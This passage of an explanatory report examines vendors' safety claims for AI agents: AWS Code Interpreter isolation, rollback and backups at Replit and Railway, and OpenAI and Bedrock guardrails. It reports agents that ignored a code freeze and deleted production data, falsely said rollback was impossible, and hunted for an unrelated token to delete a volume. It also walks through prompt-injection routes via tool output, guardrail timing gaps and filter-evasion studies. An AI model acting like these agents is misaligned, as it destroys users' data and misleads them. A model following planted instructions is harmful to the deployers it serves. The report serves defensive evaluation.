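According to Unit 42, customers in VPC mode can use the DNS filter to prevent this kind of leak. But AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, the page a deployer would follow, doesn't mention the filter. The page explains that VPC mode has no internet access by default, but its steps for Code Interpreter recommend a network with a NAT gateway, which gives private machines outbound internet access. A deployer who followed that recommendation without limiting outbound traffic would give Code Interpreter the internet access that VPC mode was supposed to prevent.

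Access to S3 also needs its own limit. Sonrai Security advises customers to route S3 traffic through an endpoint, a private connection to the service, with a policy that lists the storage the code may use. Sandbox mode has no equivalent setting, which is a good reason to choose VPC mode for sensitive data.

AWS also offers an automatic compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which fails any custom interpreter in public or sandbox mode and passes any in VPC mode. Yet AWS had told BeyondTrust that sandbox mode was "ideal for production workloads that rely on S3 data". The two positions are compatible, since a company can turn on the check because it wants private networks everywhere. But the check tests only the mode, so an interpreter in VPC mode would pass even with a NAT gateway, no DNS filter and no limit on S3.

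### The four questions at three dates

Whether the claim holds by default depends partly on how a deployer creates the interpreter. AWS supplies a ready-made one with what it calls the most restrictive options. Customers who create their own may end up in public mode without thinking about it, and sandbox mode's protections then don't apply. The code samples in AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* all use public mode, including one that names its interpreter "myTestSandbox1" and describes it as a "code sandbox". An AWS deployment library also selects public mode if the developer doesn't specify a mode.

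The answers for sandbox mode changed as follows.

| Question | October 2025 | January 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly does it cover? | The page promised complete isolation. The sandbox blocked ordinary connections but allowed S3 and lookups of any name. | The sandbox behaved as it had in October. AWS had decided to change the wording, but a reader could still have met the old version. | It blocks ordinary connections and outside lookups. It allows S3, including other organisations' storage. |
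| Does it hold under the default settings? | No. Lookups left the sandbox, and the starter kit's role could expose much more data. | No, for the same reasons. | The current description holds in sandbox mode, but some AWS samples and tools select public mode. |
| What evidence does the vendor publish? | A description without test results. AWS already had BeyondTrust's report. | A description without test results. AWS had two research teams' reports. | A more accurate description. The published tests come from outsiders. |
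| What is left to the deployer? | Limiting the role. Nothing in the wording suggested a need to plan for leaks. | Limiting the role and, for anyone who saw the new wording, deciding whether to use VPC mode. | Limiting the role and choosing the mode. VPC mode also needs a DNS filter and limits on S3 and internet access. |

A shop that had asked all four questions in October 2025 would still have missed the lookups unless it ran its own test, because the vendor's answer to the first question was wrong. But it could have limited the damage by acting on the fourth question. The refund agent can pass the forty prices to the interpreter as plain numbers, so the interpreter needs no role and no customer names. A leak through a lookup would then have exposed only the prices of some boots.

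## Rollback and backup claims: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, and rollback is meant to repair any damage the agent still causes. A *checkpoint* is a snapshot that an agent platform saves automatically as the agent works. A *backup* is a spare copy of data, and a *restore* puts that copy back into use. Deployers who think they can undo anything have less reason to limit an agent's permissions or check its work, so they need to know which data a checkpoint or backup covers.

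### A deletion during a code freeze

Replit is an online service where people build and publish apps by describing them to an agent. In its release notes, *May 16, 2025* (2025), Replit described the release as "all about safety and security" and introduced a feature called time travel, which it said would help users "recover from missteps".

Two months later Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent more than a week building an app on Replit. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. According to SaaStr, he warned Replit's agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran destructive commands on the live database and deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only an instruction to the model.

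The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so rollback could not help. Lemkin repeated this on X but soon posted a correction saying "the rollback did work" (reproduced in LatestLY). Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. The two accounts may be compatible, since Lemkin could have started the rollback himself after the agent ruled it out.

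Most of the details come from Lemkin, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) presents them as his claims. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database. The Stack says that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts, and that the term "production" overstated the status of a hastily built pet project. SaaStr, however, describes the records as live business data.

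### The manual and the agent disagreed

Replit's quick-start guide, as quoted by The Stack, contained the information Lemkin needed, which was that a rollback discarded everything after a checkpoint, including "any database changes". Before the deletion, a page by Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, also explained that each checkpoint covered both code and data and that the history typically went back up to seven days.

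The Stack's suggestion that Lemkin simply failed to read the manual is a little harsh. The guide also said a rollback affected the "entire development environment", and Lemkin had lost what he considered production data. Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, which SaaStr says it had not realised. A user who knew the manual well but assumed that test and live data were separate could reasonably have wondered whether a rollback would help.

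Lemkin also had some reason to trust the agent, which had just run the commands and seemed to be reporting their effect. But SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. A language model can answer confidently about a feature without checking whether the feature exists. Replit had supplied both a correct statement about rollback and a false one, and Lemkin received the false one while he was deciding what to do.

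This error made the product look less safe than it was, whereas most wrong safety information does the opposite. It could still have done serious harm, because a user who thinks the data is gone may start rebuilding the app by hand or let the recovery period run out. A few days later, Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* still said that the agent had deleted the data "without warning or rollback".

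### Replit's promises and its later manuals

On 20 July Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said Replit had begun to separate development databases from production databases automatically. He also promised staging environments (test copies of a live system) and a planning-only mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. He said Replit already had backups and a one-click restore. SaaStr reports that Replit would also give the agent access to Replit's internal documentation, the change most relevant to the false answer about rollback. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

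Separating the development and production databases is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Replit had this separation in beta by 24 July. Its *Development and production databases* page now says the agent can read production data through a read-only copy but cannot change it. Under the previous system, a copied app used the same database as the original, and Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026. The page still explains how to recognise an app that may use one database for both development and production.

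The agent can also affect production data indirectly by changing the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column. Replit applies the change to production when the user publishes the app. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, publishing deletes the column's data. A shop owner who can't read a database migration would have to judge such warnings carefully.

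Separation also changed what rollback does, and Replit's documentation has described it in three different ways.

- In July 2025 a rollback reverted database changes along with the code, and for most users that included live data.
- In the summer of 2026 a rollback left the database alone by default. An earlier version of Replit's *Data recovery* told users to select "Database" if they wanted to include the development database.
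- The newest version of Replit's *Data recovery* says a rollback returns the development database to its earlier state together with the code. It never touches the production database.

A user who learned the rule in one of these periods could easily apply it in another, when it didn't hold. In August 2026, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* page opened with "With Replit, you never have to worry about losing your work" and described checkpoints as complete snapshots that included the database. An information box further down the page gave the exception for the database. A reader who stopped before the box might have rolled back the code after a bad change and found the damaged data still there.

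Replit now has a separate recovery tool for production data, *point-in-time recovery*, which keeps a continuous history and can return a database to any second within it. Replit turns it on automatically with a seven-day history, and some plans allow 28 days, but users can turn it off. Users can inspect old data before restoring it, which is worth doing because a restore replaces the live data, and they can then go further back but not forward again. Rolling back the code does not change the production data, so a user who wants to return both to the same moment has to restore the database, roll back the code and publish again.

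### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was running in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

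By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single delete request. The volume held the production data, and the backups became unavailable with it. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were.

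Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The reply listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession and "the agent on the record". The explanation is weaker evidence than those terms suggest, because the model wrote it afterwards, and a model can generate a plausible reason that played no part in what it did. The deletion request, which Railway also published, is much better evidence.

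The reply also quotes a rule against destructive *git* commands, which manage versions of code. The rule, read strictly, would not have covered a request to a hosting company to delete a storage volume. If Railway had required Crane to type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message, the agent could not have completed the deletion alone, however the rule was worded.

### Which credential, and what came back

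Crane and Railway, the two parties who would know, both say the credential the agent found was a Railway token, though Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it was an AWS key. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent found the token stored on the user's machine and that the token had access to the whole account.

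Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says every Railway token had full power and that Railway had ignored requests for scoped ones. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says the right scope existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway seems right that narrower tokens existed. But it describes limits only on where these tokens work, and mentions no ordinary token that can change domains but can't delete storage. A token limited to the production project might therefore have allowed the same deletion.

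Accounts of the recovery differ mainly because people wrote them on different days. Crane published his first post a little over thirty hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and Railway couldn't say whether it would recover anything newer. Articles based only on that post make the loss look permanent. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*). Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data".

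The deletion still disrupted PocketOS and its customers. Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment service, kept billing his newest customers even though they had no accounts in the restored database. When the missing data came back, PocketOS would also have had to reconcile it with whatever its customers had entered in the meantime.

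### What Cursor and Railway had told customers

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that might alter or destroy production environments. He also cites Cursor's advice on human approval and the company's marketing of Plan Mode as read-only until the user approves a plan. Cursor's *Agent Security*, in a copy from October 2025, described guardrails as the company's primary protection, and these included manual approval of sensitive actions by default.

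Under those defaults, Cursor should have prompted the user before running a terminal command like this one. Crane does not say which approval setting he used or whether anyone accepted the command, so the deletion alone doesn't show that Cursor's approval step failed. Cursor also offers hooks, custom programs that can block an agent's commands, but the customer has to set them up. "Can stop" therefore described what Cursor could do if a customer configured it, but Crane took it to describe the product he had bought.

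Cursor's manuals are now clearer about the limits of its safety controls. *LLM safety and controls* says the list of commands allowed to run without approval is "best-effort, not a security boundary". It also says the default mode in recent versions is Auto-review, which runs some commands in a sandbox and uses a second model to allow or block the rest. Yet the September 2026 version of Cursor's *Agent Security* still says terminal commands need the user's approval by default. A deployer who reads only *Agent Security* may expect an approval prompt when there won't be one.

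Railway's manual was accurate about the danger, unlike AWS's original description of its sandbox. Railway's *Backups* begins by stating that backups enable recovery of all content stored in volumes, and lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among the caveats at the end. Crane quotes that warning and describes it as "buried" in the documentation. His complaint about its placement is fair, although PocketOS also had no recent copy of its own elsewhere.

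Railway's product looked safer than its manual indicated. A volume deleted from the dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but one deleted through the API, the interface that programs use, was gone immediately. Someone who had only used the dashboard might reasonably have expected the same protection everywhere.

Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had deleted the wrong production volume on 13 April asked whether any snapshot survived. An employee answered that API deletion was immediate and permanent, and cited the API documentation. Eleven days after that deletion, Railway's chief executive responded to Crane's first message by saying that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", although Crane seems to have encountered the same documented behaviour.

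### Railway's repairs and what they leave out

Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would also remain reversible for 48 hours. This is a good fix because it works whether an agent, a script or a developer makes the request, and it would have let Crane undo the deletion himself. But it only helps if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, whereas a business whose agent runs unattended over a long weekend could find out after the 48 hours have passed.

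The delay protects the volume, but not data deleted from inside a volume that still exists. In a later support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad described running a database command that deletes a whole group of tables, and cited the PocketOS recovery when asking for help. Replies said the two cases had different safeguards, and that Railway could do nothing without an earlier backup. An agent with database access can run the same command.

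Abdelwahab also says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not customers set up their own backups. These are meant for hardware failures and lost data centres. Customers had no button for restoring them, and for more than a day Railway could not tell Crane whether he would get his data back, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

In another forum thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway said it was separating backups from volumes so that one deletion could not remove both. Its backup page still carried the old warning in December 2026. Railway may have finished the work without updating the page, but deployers should assume the warning applies until a test shows that backups survive the deletion of a volume.

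Railway now steers agents towards its own connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of functions. This is much safer than an old token in a file. But Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a tool in the set, and the connection does not remove other tokens from a developer's disk. The PocketOS agent went looking for a token even though its task did not call for one.

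### What rollback can and cannot undo

Code is the easiest thing to recover, since programmers have been keeping every version of it for decades. Yet the checkpoints in coding tools don't capture every change. Cursor says its checkpoints track only the agent's changes to the codebase, and advises users to keep permanent history in Git. Tabnine, which makes another coding tool, warns that shell commands that modify files do not trigger a checkpoint. Its tool also creates no checkpoints when approval prompts are off, so a user who turns them off to work faster loses both protections.

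Cursor checkpoints don't cover requests to a hosting company. The PocketOS deletion was such a request and changed nothing in the local codebase, so a checkpoint would have had nothing to restore.

| What the agent changed | What can bring it back | Where that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A checkpoint, or version control such as Git | Cursor's checkpoints cover only the agent's own edits, and Tabnine's miss shell commands |
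| Development data | A rollback that includes the database | Replit has changed whether this happens by default |
| Production data | A separate restore from a backup or to a point in time | It loses newer entries and reaches back only as far as the history kept |
| Backups stored with the data | A delayed deletion, or another copy elsewhere | One request can remove the data and these backups together |
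| Sent email and payments | A correction or a return payment | The email has been read, and a restored database may have no record of either |

The last row is a particular problem for the refund agent, because a restored order may no longer show that the agent refunded it. If the customer writes again, the agent may check the order, find no refund and pay a second time. The shop would need to compare the restored table with the payment company's records before turning the agent back on. PocketOS had a similar problem when Stripe kept billing customers who were no longer in its database.

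A rollback can also do damage by restoring too much. Replit's rollback returns the agent's memory to its earlier state along with the files, so the agent may lose what it learned about the fault after the checkpoint. Anyone who plans to retry the task can record the cause outside the project.

### Thirteen hours of data and two hours of outage

Suppose the shop backs up its database every day at 02:00. At 15:00 an agent deletes the database, and by 17:00 the shop has restored the backup.

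- The backup holds nothing after 02:00, so the shop loses 15:00 − 02:00 = 13 hours of data.
- The shop has no working database from 15:00 until 17:00, so the outage lasts 2 hours.

If the shop takes twenty orders an hour, 260 paid orders are missing from the restored database, and about forty more customers found the shop closed. Engineers use the term recovery point for the data loss and recovery time for the outage. A faster restore would shorten the outage but recover none of the 260 orders. To recover those, the shop would have needed more frequent backups or point-in-time recovery, which might have returned the database to its state at 14:59.

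A customer whose vendor offers "daily backups" can still lose nearly 24 hours of data if the deletion comes just before the next backup. PocketOS had a working database again within about a day, but at first it was missing three months of data.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices the damage at once. If the agent corrupts some orders at 15:00 on Monday and staff find out at 11:00 on Tuesday, Tuesday's 02:00 backup contains the same errors. The last clean copy is from 02:00 on Monday, and restoring it would discard 33 hours of orders, most of them correct. It would be better to load the old copy into a separate database and copy back only the damaged rows. Railway's point-in-time recovery makes this fairly easy because it creates a new database beside the original. Replit's restore replaces the live data, though a user can view the old rows first.

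The two-hour figure is a guess until the shop has tested a restore. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to protecting a common type of database, says "A backup you have never restored is unverified." It recommends exporting the database, restoring the export into a scratch database, comparing the number of rows, and recording how long the restore took and how old the export was. Those last two measurements give the shop its own recovery time and recovery point, so it doesn't have to infer them from a product page.

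The same guide says that only exports kept elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. Yet its first option for automating these exports is to create a storage bucket in the same Railway project. A community member pointed out in the best-practices thread that such a bucket would disappear with the project, although Railway allows 48 hours to recover one. An agent with an account-wide token could reach both copies anyway. The shop would do better to use the same script to store a copy with a different company, under a password that no agent can find.

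### Research on reversible actions

In *GoEX* (2024), Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose building an undo function into the software that runs an agent's actions. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to judge the code beforehand. Their design lets a person reverse an action where an undo exists, and otherwise confines the damage by limiting what the agent can reach.

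The argument fits the refund agent fairly well. A member of staff might not understand a database command, but would see at once that yesterday's orders were missing. However, reviewing an action afterwards is safe only if the undo works and covers everything the action touched. The interface the PocketOS agent used had no undo at the time, so the design would have had to rely on confinement, and an account-wide token left very little confined. The proposal's two parts also protect against different mistakes, since an undo helps when the agent misuses an action it was allowed to take, and a narrow permission stops an action nobody expected.

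### Counting deletions

Published cases show that these deletions happen, but can't be used to estimate how often. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, groups The Register's article on Replit with four others under one incident, so it counts the deletion only once. But the database includes only what people report, and a small business that restores its data from a backup has little reason to report the deletion.

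Crane lists several failures involving Cursor. One was a bug in Plan Mode, which a Cursor team member acknowledged in December 2025 after an agent deleted files despite being told to run nothing. Another user lost a dissertation and an operating system, and in a third case the deletion of a website's content system cost $57,000. Crane was gathering evidence against a vendor he blamed, so his list shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. Similar failures have occurred with other tools. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files.

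Calculating a rate would require the number of tasks that agents completed without deleting anything, which the vendors are in the best position to know. The rate would also need to be compared with the rate for people. On 13 April, a Railway customer lost a production volume after choosing the wrong one without using an agent, and the API deleted it just as quickly.

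## A guardrail claim: the OpenAI Agents SDK and Amazon Bedrock

Restoring a database doesn't recover money already refunded, so a shop would rather stop a bad refund before it goes out. A guardrail is meant to do this, but whether it can depends on which text it checks, when it runs and how well it detects attacks.

The OpenAI Agents SDK is an open-source kit for building agents, and it lets developers add their own checks. Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running AI models, and Bedrock Guardrails is its set of ready-made filters for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data.

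### What each kind of check covers

In the SDK, a guardrail is a function that checks whether some text should stop the run. It can apply a simple rule or use a second, cheaper model. If the text fails the check, the function triggers a *tripwire*, and the SDK raises an error and halts the run. OpenAI describes three kinds of guardrail on the SDK's manual page, *Guardrails*, and in a more general guide, *Guardrails and human review*.

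- An *input guardrail* reads the user's initial message. It runs only if its agent is the first in the chain.
- An *output guardrail* reads the final answer. It runs only for the agent that produces that answer.
- A *tool guardrail* runs before or after a tool call, every time an agent uses that tool. It can reject the call, replace the result or halt the run. It works only on function tools, which developers write as ordinary code.

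Suppose the shop has a reception agent that sorts messages and passes refund requests to the refund agent. An input guardrail on the refund agent would never run, because the refund agent is not the first agent in the chain. An input guardrail on the reception agent would check the customer's complaint, but not the order notes or spreadsheets that the refund agent opens later. An output guardrail could catch a rude reply or a leaked address, but by then the refund agent would already have sent the refund.

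A tool guardrail suits refunds much better. The shop can attach a rule to the refund tool that rejects any amount above €200, and the rule applies whichever agent makes the call and whatever text led to it. OpenAI likewise advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

But tool guardrails don't cover the tools OpenAI hosts itself or the SDK's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files. This exclusion is serious because shell commands can do more damage than most tools a shop would write. OpenAI recommends human approval for shell commands, but that has its own problems, as the case of Claude Code shows.

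### A refund issued before the block

By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent, so the agent doesn't wait for the check to pass. OpenAI warns that if the check fails, "the model may already have consumed tokens or run tools". Developers can change one setting to make the guardrail *blocking*, which means the agent starts only after the check has passed.

Suppose a customer's message contains a prompt injection. The check takes 900 milliseconds to recognise it, and the agent calls the refund tool 600 milliseconds after starting.

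| Time | Parallel (default) | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The check and the agent both start | Only the check starts |
| 600 ms | The agent calls the refund tool | The agent is still waiting |
| 900 ms | The check fails and the SDK halts the run, 300 ms after the refund call | The check fails and the agent never starts |
| Result | The customer has the money | No refund |

In the parallel case, the guardrail correctly detected the attack, and the shop's program received an error as a result. An employee who saw only that error would probably conclude that no money had moved.

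The guardrail stops the refund only if the check finishes before the agent calls the refund tool. If the agent looks up the order and the policy first, it may not call the tool until 1,600 milliseconds, after the check has finished. A developer could therefore test the guardrail many times and see it work. The same guardrail could later fail if the check runs slowly on a busy day or the developer switches the agent to a faster model.

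Blocking removes the race but delays honest customers' refund calls, which start at 900 + 600 = 1,500 milliseconds instead of 600. A developer could instead let the model plan while the check runs and hold back only the tool calls. An honest customer's refund would then start at 900 milliseconds, when the check finishes, and a fraudulent refund would never start. OpenAI documents no such mode for input guardrails, though a developer could probably build one with a tool guardrail that waits for the input check.

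### Why parallel stayed the default

In March 2025 a GitHub user, rach (2025), proposed in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* that the SDK make the agent wait for its input guardrails to finish. The proposal gave the example of an agent with access to files and a guardrail against deleting them. The agent might delete a file while the guardrail was still running.

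A maintainer closed the proposal three days later, calling the existing behaviour "intended/documented". Anyone who wanted the check to finish first could run it separately with a few lines of code. When rach asked why, the maintainer cited latency, since most messages pass the check and by then a parallel agent has already made progress. rach accepted that a workaround was possible "now that I know the behavior".

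Other developers still didn't know this. In a later bug report, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, adeelmc listed "No tools should be called" as the expected result of a failed check. The guardrail had raised its error correctly, but OpenAI's record of the run showed tools executing anyway. OpenAI has since added the blocking setting and described the risk in the manual, but guardrails still run in parallel by default.

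The latency argument is a good one for many agents, because the losses from a late check are too small to justify delaying every conversation. OpenAI's standard example is a support agent whose guardrail catches customers asking for help with their maths homework. If the check comes too late, the company has paid for a fraction of a second of an expensive model's work, and the customer still doesn't get the answer. An agent that only reads public product pages can also do little harm in 900 milliseconds.

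The argument fails once a tool can move money or delete something, because a refund, for example, may go out before the check finishes. Developers can tell which tools are harmless, but the SDK can't easily detect this automatically. A safer default would be to make any agent with tools wait for the check, and let developers choose parallel checks where speed matters more. That would slow down many agents whose tools only look things up, which is presumably part of why OpenAI hasn't done it.

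### What a developer would expect

The table for choosing controls in OpenAI's general guide recommends input guardrails to block disallowed requests "before the main model runs". By default, however, the guardrails run in parallel with the model. The guide later explains when to use blocking and when to use parallel checks, and its sample code turns blocking on, but it doesn't state which is the default.

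Developers who copy OpenAI's samples get blocking checks, because the sample in the SDK manual also turns blocking on. But the manual's sample has its condition reversed, so the guardrail stops every message that is not about maths homework and lets the homework through. A developer would find this within minutes, because ordinary customers would get errors. A parallel check that occasionally finishes too late to stop the agent is much harder to notice.

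Third-party guides repeat the simpler description. Team 400 (2026), a consultancy, introduces an input guardrail as something that "runs before the main agent starts processing". A lesson from CodeSignal, which teaches programming, lists "preventing inappropriate requests from reaching your agents" as one function of input guardrails. Both descriptions are true of a blocking check, but a reader who stopped there would have no reason to look for a setting.

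OpenAI uses clearer names in its separate Guardrails library, which divides checks into a "preflight" stage that runs before the model call and an "input" stage that OpenAI says runs in parallel with it. Someone choosing between the two would at least ask how they differ.

### What an attached guardrail checks in Bedrock

Bedrock's problem is coverage rather than timing. In a plain model call, Bedrock checks the prompt first. If the prompt fails, Bedrock returns a blocked message and discards the model's output, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. This is adequate for a chatbot because a discarded answer has no effect.

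Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, also lets a customer attach a guardrail. *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an AWS blog post that survives in a copy, lists four places where a planted instruction can do harm: the user's input, the input to a tool, the output from a tool and the final answer. According to the post, an attached guardrail covers only the user's input and the final answer, because the service "doesn't pass tool input and output through guardrails".

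In the post's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise some emails, one of which contains hidden instructions, and the agent deletes the whole inbox. The request is harmless, so the input check passes it. The summary may also look harmless. The hidden instructions arrive in a tool's output and the deletion is sent as a tool's input, and the guardrail checks neither. The refund agent could fail in the same way if a customer planted the instruction in an order note, then asked when the boots would arrive.

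AWS told developers to close the gap by calling the filter from inside the code that runs each tool. It also suggested asking the user to confirm actions that change data. A third suggestion was to have the model write its full plan at the start, then refuse any action not in the plan. An instruction in an email then can't add a deletion to the plan, but a malicious request from the user could still corrupt it.

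A deployer who read only the manual might miss all this. According to AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guardrail on an agent applies to prompts sent to the agent and responses returned from it. AWS's *Implement safeguards for your application by associating a guardrail with your agent* refers to "model responses or user messages". Both descriptions are accurate, but neither mentions tools.

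AWS's *Prompt injection security* is the manual page that most needs a warning about unchecked tool output, but it doesn't include one. It states that customers are responsible for preventing prompt injection under the shared responsibility model. It recommends attaching a guardrail to the agent, adding a prompt that screens user input, and giving clear instructions on what the agent may do. The page also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases, but according to the blog post, indirect prompt injection has no effective standard fix like the one for SQL injection.

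According to Trend Micro, a security company, deleting a guardrail removes all filtering from the agents that use it but doesn't update their configurations. These still list a guardrail, so the agents would pass a simple compliance check.

### Tool calls since June 2026

AWS now offers several ways to check tool inputs and outputs, but the deployer has to set them up. According to the manual, the guardrail that customers attach to a Bedrock agent still covers only prompts and responses.

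The strongest new option is in AgentCore, the agent platform that includes Code Interpreter. AgentCore has a gateway that agents can use to reach their tools, and a policy feature that permits or forbids each call. On 17 June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policies could use the filters on both the inputs to tools and the results of agents' actions. The gateway sits outside the agent's code, so a prompt attack can't make the model skip the check. AWS says a policy can also combine a prompt-attack score with rules about a tool's inputs, so the shop could enforce its €200 limit in the same place. But as AWS describes it, the policy applies to actions that go through the gateway, so it wouldn't check a refund if the shop's agent called the payment company directly.

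A day earlier, AWS had released InvokeGuardrailChecks, an interface that developers can call at any step of an agent's work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes it as detect-only. It returns a score, and the developer's own code must determine whether to block, retry or carry on.

Copying the sample code for a complete agent in AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* would leave a large gap, because it checks only the user's message for prompt attacks. It checks tool output for violence, hate, email addresses and US social security numbers, so it would not look for an instruction hidden in an order note. It also does nothing with the tool-output scores. AWS left a comment there telling developers to add their own response.

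*Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, another AWS post, is unusually direct about what happens when only the model is checked: "Tool parameters pass through unchecked." Strands is AWS's kit for building agents. The post's sample code adds a check before each tool call and another on the result.

The pre-call check in that sample examines only text inputs, so it would skip a refund amount that the agent passes as a number. Checking the number wouldn't help much, because a filter for harmful language isn't designed to flag a €2,000 refund on a valid order. The post recommends combining such filters with fixed rules, and for refunds the fixed rule provides most of the protection.

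AWS may soon offer guardrails against attacks that build up over a conversation. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), a news summary, reports that on 29 November AWS began a preview of checks that take earlier messages into account. The checks are meant to catch attacks spread over several turns or hidden in tool results, and they can examine a tool call before it runs. They are available only in two US regions, to customers AWS has approved, and the announcement gave no detection rates.

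### How often filters miss an attack

A check that runs on the right text at the right time can still miss an attack. Attackers can see which messages get through and change the ones that don't, so a filter's score on a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence of how well it will stop someone who keeps trying.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) tested twelve published defences, including several filters, against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Hackett and colleagues (*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, 2025) tested six filters, including products from Microsoft and Meta, and found that some techniques evaded some filters every time.

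Neither team tested Bedrock's filters, so their results don't show how often those filters miss attacks. The results also reflect what a determined attacker with time and skill can do. A customer trying to get a free pair of boots may just paste a trick from a forum, and a filter could well stop that. So filters are still worth having, as long as deployers don't rely on them to stop determined attackers.

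AWS's advice is consistent with the research. AWS says its guardrails can be "highly effective" against prompt injection, but that "systems should not rely on these defenses alone". It recommends that customers run their own attack tests after every change to the system and record how many attacks the filter detects and how many harmless messages it blocks. The advice includes neither figure. The most prominent number on the product page, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, is "up to 99% accuracy", which describes a feature for identifying correct model responses. A hurried buyer could mistake it for the share of attacks the filters stop.

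The threshold also affects how many attacks get through. In AWS's launch post for InvokeGuardrailChecks, a textbook attack that tells a banking assistant to ignore its instructions and reveal them scores 0.8 out of 1. The sample agent blocks prompt attacks that score 0.8 or above, so it only just blocks this one. Scores move in steps of 0.2, and an attack that scored 0.6 would pass. The shop could lower the threshold to 0.6, but it would then also block some customers who are merely angry or write oddly, and it can find out how many only by testing this on its own messages.

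### An accurate page with a generous name

OpenAI's manual makes no false claim about input guardrails. It states the default, describes the danger in one sentence and gives the setting that removes it. The general guide is less accurate, because its table describes protection that the default doesn't provide. AWS's manual is accurate about where an attached guardrail applies, and AWS's bloggers were open about the rest. This is better than AWS's original description of its sandbox as "complete isolation", which was wrong on any reading.

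The name "guardrail" still suggests more protection than either product provides. An "input guardrail" in the SDK checks only the first message, and the agent may act before the check finishes. Few developers would assume the same coverage from a "first-message check". A guardrail "associated with" a Bedrock agent sounds as though it covers the agent, but it covers only the conversation. The vendors are only partly to blame, since the whole industry uses the word, but they do decide where in their documentation the exceptions appear.

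The shop can test its own guardrail fairly easily. It replaces the refund tool with a dummy that records each call but pays no refunds, then sends the agent a message that the check is certain to reject. Whether the dummy recorded a call matters more than whether the guardrail raised an error. The shop should repeat the test a few hundred times, sometimes under heavy load, because a parallel check may usually finish before the agent calls the tool but occasionally finish too late. It should then move the hostile sentence from the message into an order note and repeat all the tests.

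## A data-protection claim: Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their contacts, sales and complaints. Its Agentforce product adds agents that work on those records. A developer can replace a refund tool with a dummy and watch what the agent does, but many people who build Agentforce agents are not developers. A company's Salesforce administrator describes the agent's job in ordinary language and picks its actions from a library, or builds new ones with little or no code. The administrator may never see what the agent sends to the model, and so depends heavily on Salesforce's description of it.

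Much of that description concerns the Einstein Trust Layer, a set of protections between Salesforce's software and the language models it uses. Salesforce's *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, a unit on the company's free learning site, says these protections protect data "so you don’t have to worry about where your data might end up".

### What the Trust Layer protects against

Salesforce's *Trust Layer*, a page in the Agentforce developer guide, lists five protections. Each addresses a different risk.

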